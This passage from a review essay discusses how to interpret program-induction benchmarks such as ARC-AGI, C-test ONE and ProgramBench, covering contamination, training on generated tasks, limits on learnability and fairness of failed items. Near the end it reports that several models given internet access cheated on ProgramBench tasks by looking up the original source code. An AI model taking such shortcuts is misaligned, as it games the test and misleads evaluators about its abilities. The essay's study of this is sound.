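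A harness can also raise scores without containing anything specific to ARC. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how two general settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other condensed long histories. The model then completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Some of the early failures therefore came from forgetting and are weak evidence about the model's ability to find a rule.

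The rise from 0.5 to 100 per cent in eight months could reflect better general reasoning, practice on similar games or both, and the scores don't show which. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is. Pure memorisation is implausible because the hidden games have different mechanics, but the controls, grid and level structure stay the same, and a model can practise those.

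The competition entries are easier to interpret because their builders describe their methods. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system whose public leaderboard scores were 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. On the games, its agents try a few actions at a time and write confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files. Frieder didn't train any weights on the test games, which rules out instance contamination through training. But the whole system was an entry for these two competitions, so the scores show skill at ARC tasks and are much weaker evidence of skill at other kinds of induction.

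### Generators as training data

Developers now build generators for training as well as testing. Reasoning Gym, a library from 2025, offers more than 100 kinds of puzzle and game with automatic checking, so a model can be trained on them by trial and error. Reasoning Core has only 28 kinds of task but draws each from a broader range. For example, Reasoning Gym includes particular planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, while Reasoning Core also generates the planning world, including its objects and permitted actions. Reasoning Core's other tasks cover logic, grammars, equations and the induction of symbolic rules.

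Lacombe and colleagues mixed these tasks into the training data of two small models, with 56 and 68 million parameters. They added up to 500 million tokens of generated material to 500 million tokens of ordinary text or instructions. They then measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answers in PlatinumBench, a set of 15 tasks in mathematics, logic and reading tables. The generated material raised this probability for all three sources of ordinary data, and the best ratio seemed to be one generated token for every two ordinary ones.

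PlatinumBench did not come from the training generators, so this is some evidence of transfer, but it is weak because the models with added material also trained on more tokens. A fair comparison would have given the other models an equal amount of other material. Lacombe and colleagues didn't test larger models, training by trial and error, or transfer to informal problems such as legal reasoning.

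Other results on transfer are mixed. Lacombe and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained on BlocksWorld, a planning problem about stacking blocks, fail on minor variations of it. SeqCoder, the model trained for the KoLMogorov Test, did well on new sequences from its own generator but failed on nearly all the real ones. But Naik and colleagues report from their earlier work that language models reconstructed real sound changes better after training on consistent artificial ones than after training on real ones. Training on generated items can evidently help with real ones if the generator captures the structure of the real problem.

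### When practice is legitimate

ARC Prize accepts a kind of practice in its competition that it treats as unfair on its official leaderboard. The team that won the 2025 competition made heavy use of artificially generated tasks. The leaderboard for the third version of the benchmark aims to discount gains from training on imitation games.

This is consistent because the two rankings support different claims. A competition entrant claims to solve ARC tasks, and practising them is an ordinary way to improve. The official leaderboard is supposed to measure how well a model handles problems nobody prepared it for. Practice on imitations undermines that claim even if the model did learn every rule it uses.

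A developer could reply that models acquire general reasoning by practicing on many kinds of generated task. Lacombe and colleagues build their generators in that hope. *ARC-AGI-3* accepts a version of this argument about harnesses, and expects their most general ideas to end up inside the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. The disagreement is then about how well training transfers. Training on one family of rules does little harm to the test if it helps equally with unrelated families, but if it helps only with that family, a high score mostly reflects preparation.

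An experiment with a held-out generator could settle whether a particular model has mainly learned one generator's family of tasks. Suppose a model solves 30 per cent of the items from each of two generators, A and B. After training on A alone, it solves 90 per cent of fresh items from A. If it then solves only 35 per cent of the items from B, a twelfth of the gain has transferred (5 points out of 60), and the model has mainly learned A's family of tasks. If it solves 80 per cent of the items from B, five sixths of the gain has transferred.

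The result means little if B uses the same operations as A under different names, since the model would then be solving the same family again. B should use different operations and combine them differently. A second copy of the model should train for just as long on unrelated material, because some of the improvement on B might come from extra training of any kind or from learning the answer format. Several held-out generators would be better than one, since a single B may happen to resemble A.

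Outsiders can't run this experiment on a commercial model, because they can't retrain it and don't know what its developer trained it on. They can instead compare its results on an established generator and a new one. A large drop on the new one would suggest familiarity with the old one, but only if the items are equally hard. Checking this requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't rely on models trained on the old generator. C-test ONE's measure of difficulty in bits might work, although its reference models disagree widely on individual items.

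A new generator also becomes less useful as it is used. Hernández-Orallo published all the C-test ONE items and the code that generated them, so other researchers can check the results, but developers can also train on the items and code. Keeping the code secret only delays the problem, because every test of a commercial model sends items to the company that runs it. With enough items, the company could have a model write similar ones.

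## What limits the scores once humans do not

A new item from a secret generator can still be impossible for every examinee. The examples may not contain enough information to identify the hidden program, or finding it may take more computation than anyone has. People catch most of these faults when they must solve each item before it is used in a test, but a generator does not detect them.

### How much the examples can reveal

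Suppose the hidden program answers yes or no to each input, and the examinee sees m answers. There are 2^m possible sequences of m answers. The examinee's guess depends only on which sequence it saw, so it can be right about at most 2^m different behaviours. If the generator picks one of 2^100 behaviours with equal probability, the target is worth 100 bits, and

chance of identifying it ≤ 2^m / 2^100.

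This limit is 1 for 100 answers, 1/2 for 99 and 1/1,024 for 90. Letting examinees choose their own inputs doesn't raise it, because each choice can depend only on the answers so far. If some behaviours are more probable than others, the limit is the combined probability of the 2^m most probable ones.

Outputs with more possible values can carry more information. A byte carries up to 8 bits, so 13 bytes might be enough for a 100-bit target. But most outputs carry less than their maximum. If a program outputs yes for one input in a hundred, each answer carries only about 0.08 bits on average, and the same target needs at least about 1,240 answers.

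Even that many answers may not be enough. If the hidden program outputs "no" for every input except a secret 100-bit password, each wrong guess rules out only one possible program, so an examinee would on average have to try about half of the 2^100 possibilities. Yet an examinee that always predicts "no" would be right on almost every input, so it would get a nearly perfect score on a test of predictions but fail a test that requires the program.

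Seeing 90 entries in a table of 100 random bits doesn't help an examinee predict the other ten, so nobody can expect to get more than half of those right.

### Short programs that no efficient learner can predict

Some programs are short, fast and fully determined by a few outputs, yet apparently impossible to learn. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build them in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986).

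They start with a pseudorandom generator G, a fast procedure that stretches a random string of n bits into 2n bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. Call the two halves of its output G₀ and G₁. The hidden program contains a secret key k of n bits, and each bit of the input decides which half to keep. For the input 101,

f(101) = G₁(G₀(G₁(k))).

This amounts to walking down a binary tree from k. With 128-bit inputs the tree has 2^128 end points, but reaching any one of them takes only 128 steps. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved that an efficient method for telling such a function from a truly random one could also be used to tell G's output from random bits.

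It follows that no efficient learner can predict the function noticeably better than chance, even if it can look up outputs for inputs of its choice. Suppose one could predict the first bit of a new output 60 per cent of the time. On a truly random function it would be right only half the time, so its success rate could be used to tell the two kinds of function apart, which no efficient method can do.

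Two outputs of 128 bits would normally fit only one key, so they contain enough information to identify it. But there are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys, and a machine that tried 10^18 of them a second would need about ten trillion years to test them all. In C-test ONE, by comparison, the strongest examinees succeeded on most attempts at items rated between 100 and 150 bits. Items with similar ratings can therefore be either solvable or practically impossible, because the rating reflects how much computation a blind search would take, and only some items contain clues that shorten the search.

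Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant extended the problem to much weaker programs in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, first presented in 1989. RSA encryption, which scrambles a message m into the remainder of m^e after division by N, illustrates their argument. With e = 3 and N = 33, the message 5 becomes 26, because 125 leaves a remainder of 26. Let the hidden function take the scrambled number and report whether the original message was odd or even. A learner might see

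26 → odd, 31 → even, 8 → even.

Anyone can produce such examples by picking messages and scrambling them, so the learner could have made them itself. If it could learn from them to predict new cases better than chance, it would have found a weakness in RSA. Predicting new cases is easy when N is 33, but nobody knows how to do it when N has 600 digits.

Kearns and Valiant showed that, with a suitable encoding of the input, functions like this can be computed by Boolean formulas, which use only "and", "or" and "not", and by finite automata, which read the input once and have a fixed number of internal states. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn either class from random examples, whatever form its answer takes.

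How a test supplies its examples can change what limits the scores. In 1987 Dana Angluin published an efficient algorithm that learns any finite automaton if it can choose inputs and receives a counterexample whenever its proposal is wrong. CodeARC supplies examples in much the same way. Pseudorandom functions, however, remain unpredictable even when the learner chooses the inputs.

All these results rest on unproven assumptions. They describe what happens as keys grow, so they guarantee nothing about a particular function with a 128-bit key. They show that unlearnable programs exist, but not that a generator would often draw one.

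Longer programs do not always make a better test. Suppose a designer hides a key in each item and gradually lengthens the key. At 20 bits, an examinee that can run code quickly tries all of the roughly one million keys. At 128 bits, every examinee fails. In between, success depends only on computing power, so no key length separates better reasoners from worse ones. A thousand times more computing power lets an examinee find keys about ten bits longer.

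### Is ProgramBench impossible?

When every examinee fails an item, the examiner needs other evidence that the item was fair. This became a practical question in May 2026 with the release of ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds a program by running it and reading its documentation, without reading its code. Each of the 200 tasks has hidden tests, with a median of 770, and the agent resolves a task only by passing all of them. *ProgramBench* reports results for nine models, none of which resolved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 per cent of the tests on 3 per cent of the tasks.

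*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* blames the tests. The AI agent that wrote them could read the original source code, so it could test features that an examinee had no way of knowing about. The critique's example is seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, whose tests cover two subcommands that the examinee's documentation doesn't mention. An audit in *ProgramBench* found no test of an undocumented subcommand in any of the 200 tasks, but the seqtk example suggests that the audit missed at least one case.

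"Impossible" is too strong even for seqtk, because an agent could find one of the two subcommands, `kfreq`, by brute force. There are 26^5, or about 11.9 million, names of five lower-case letters, and an agent that tried 1,000 a second would get through them in 3.3 hours, within the six-hour limit. At that rate, finding a hidden command of ten random letters would take up to 4,500 years. Finding `kfreq` this way would show persistence but hardly any skill at induction.

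John Yang, first author of the ProgramBench paper, discussed such doubts in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026). A week after the release, GPT-5.5 had resolved a task by rebuilding cmatrix, a terminal animation. Yang recalled that people had also called SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of real software issues, impossible when it came out. GPT-5.5's success disproves the claim that the whole benchmark is impossible, but it is little evidence about whether seqtk can be solved, since cmatrix is one of the easiest tasks.

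Yang also points out that every task has a reference solution. This proves that someone could write the program, but not that an outsider could work out everything it does by running it.

A task counts as solved only if the agent passes every test, so a single unfair test that no agent can pass holds the score at zero permanently, though it would barely lower the share of tests passed. The rule also magnifies small differences in reliability. If an agent has a 99 per cent chance of passing each of 770 tests, and the chances are independent, it passes all of them 0.04 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent it succeeds 46 per cent of the time, and at 99.99 per cent, 93 per cent. Almost the whole range of the score therefore falls between 99 and 100 per cent reliability on each test.

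Two other benchmarks put more work into fairness. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* has 50 tasks of the same kind. Up to 15 separate runs by five AI models propose the tests, other agents look for leaks and unfair demands, and people decide the doubtful cases. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, has 25 target programs, and its designers say they know each task provides enough information. Their best evidence is that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, and passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. But the model may have seen gotree's public source code in training, and its success doesn't show that the tasks every model failed provide enough information.

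### Evidence that a failed item was fair

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The generator's own program | Some program gives the key | Whether the examples single it out, and whether anyone could find it |
| A weaker model reaches the key when given the rule | The rule is clear enough to follow | Whether anyone could find the rule |
| A known learner recovers the program from the same examples | The examples are sufficient and the search is feasible | Whether items beyond the learner's reach are fair |
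| Another examinee solves the item | The item is solvable | Whether the items that everyone fails are fair |

C-test ONE relies on the second kind of evidence. The third kind is the strongest an examiner can have before the test. Characteristic samples are a special case of it, in which a proof guarantees that the learner succeeds. Hocquette and colleagues relied instead on their experiment, in which an expert's examples led to a perfect program for each list operation. They note that one such success is enough, since they claim only that a sufficient set of examples exists. Most of their systems started with useful building blocks, such as "head", "tail" and "max". An examinee without them faces a harder problem, so the result applies less well to it.

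A known learner becomes the new ceiling, because the examiner loses the proof if an item is harder than the best existing learner can manage. One way around this is to give the learner more time than the examinee. There are about a trillion programs of 40 bits, and an examiner with a large computer could run them all for a limited number of steps and confirm that only one fits. An examinee that found it in ten minutes on a laptop would show that it can search far more cleverly than the examiner. At 80 bits, there would be about a trillion times as many programs, and the examiner could no longer run them all.

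For harder items, the examiner has only the first two kinds of evidence, neither of which shows that anyone could find the rule. A zero on such an item may mean that the examinee is too weak, that the examples are insufficient or that the hidden program behaves like a cipher. If success falls gradually as items get harder, items slightly harder than those already solved are probably fair too. That inference gets weaker as the items get harder still, and it fails completely if one of them has a cipher-like rule.

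### What people do with list functions

Joshua Rule and colleagues tested people on 100 hidden rules that turn one list of numbers into another. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (2024) reports the results, which are the main human results for this kind of task. Rule explained in earlier work, cited by Hocquette and colleagues, that lists suit such a test because a number in a list can be a symbol, a position or a quantity.

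Rule and colleagues compared people with several computer models of learning. Models that build programs piece by piece get worse quickly as the rules become more complex. Their own model, HL, searches through ways of revising a program. For example, it might start with a program that only maps [3, 7] to 3, then replace the numbers with variables to get the rule "return the first element". HL fitted the human results better than the other models and needed orders of magnitude less search. The computation HL needed to match the median person was consistent with a conservative estimate of how much thinking people can do in the time.

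If a rule takes 40 bits to write out directly but only 15 bits of revisions to reach, this kind of shortcut makes a blind search about 33 million times shorter. The result also shows that a specialised program can match the median person on list functions, so human-level performance on them is weak evidence that a machine has a person's wider abilities.

### Do induction scores predict other abilities?

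The largest correlation comes from compression, a related task. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how many bits per character 31 language models needed to encode recent text, code and mathematics papers, and compared this with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks. Models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each of three areas.

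This supports a link between prediction and general ability, but it is poor evidence for program induction tests. The models compressed text by predicting the next word or fragment, which draws on everything they have learned about language and the world but does not require finding a hidden program. The KoLMogorov Test's SeqCoder did well only on synthetic sequences, which shows how much skill at program induction and general ability can differ.

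The direct evidence is C-test ONE's correlation with Epoch's index and PBEBench's correlation with success on real sound changes, and each covers only about ten models. Large, well-trained models do better at nearly everything, so many tests would produce similar correlations. Induction tests also do not always agree with one another; SuperARC, for example, ranks GPT-4.5 first and gives GPT-5.2 a score of zero.

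Some of C-test ONE's correlation may come from knowledge. Hernández-Orallo reports that models tend to fail on items with many operations to work out and few facts to recall, which are the purest tests of induction in the set. A correlation on those items alone would be better evidence of what induction predicts, but there are probably too few of them for it to be reliable.

### What tools and computing power add

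A blind search gains one bit with each doubling of computing power. Epoch AI's current MirrorCode leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, ten times the limit for most tasks in the original experiments. A blind search would gain 3.3 bits from that increase. One attempt on a large task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Even so, The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56 per cent and that every model failed on the most complex programs.

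More effort doesn't reliably bring better results across models either. On ProgramBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost an average of $27.09 per task and passed at least 95 per cent of the tests on 1.6 per cent of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $3.81 per task and reached the same threshold on 3.0 per cent. GPT-5.4 typically issued just 17 commands before submitting its work. Because the models ended 98.1 per cent of runs themselves, *ProgramBench* concludes that the limits on time and steps did not constrain them. That is fair, but some of the failures may have occurred because models stopped exploring too soon. Yang calls ProgramBench a test of curiosity for this reason.

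Some tools let a model skip induction altogether. When the ProgramBench team gave four models internet access, it flagged three of them for cheating on 20 to 36 per cent of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code. A panel of nine AI judges decided each case, and for those three models the judges disagreed on 40 to 57 per cent of tasks. A code interpreter is easier to justify, because the test-taker still has to decide what to search for. But it can change scores so much, as PBEBench's reusable solvers did, that results with and without it should be ranked separately.

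A high score on difficult items shows more than raw computing power. Nobody can search 2^100 programs blindly, so an examinee that regularly solves items worth 100 bits must use knowledge that narrows the search. The score leaves open where that knowledge came from and how widely it applies. A student wrote it into Sanghi's IQ-test program, and researchers built it into HL. A language model may have learned it from human writing or from practice on the same generator. A high score on one generator mainly shows skill at finding the programs that generator tends to produce. General ability becomes the better explanation if the model also does well on several generators with unfamiliar operations, using the same tools and budget.
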